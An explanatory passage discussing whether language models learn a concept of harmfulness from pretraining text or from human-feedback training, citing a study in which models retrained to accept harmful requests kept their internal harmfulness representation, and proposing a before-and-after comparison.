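Developers trained the chatbots in this dispute first on text and then using people's judgements of good and bad answers. GPT-4's sensible replies could come from either stage, so they don't show that models learned about harm from text alone. Zhao and colleagues likewise studied models already trained to follow instructions, so their results don't show whether the harmfulness direction existed before developers trained the models to refuse some requests.

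When they retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' representation of harmfulness hardly changed. This fits a hypothesis they mention, that models gain most of their knowledge from text and that later training mainly changes the models' responses. But it doesn't prove the hypothesis, since a concept that a model learned late could also survive further training.

Researchers could compare the same model before and after the feedback stage. If the harmfulness direction was just as accurate before that stage, feedback wasn't needed to form it. That still wouldn't show that a machine can learn the concept without learning about values, because the training text is full of people praising, complaining and apologising. Deleting every sentence that contains a judgement wouldn't remove all the information about values. A model could still learn what people like to eat from recipes,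 which changes they count as damage from repair manuals, and whom they want to protect from a label that says to keep bleach away from children.
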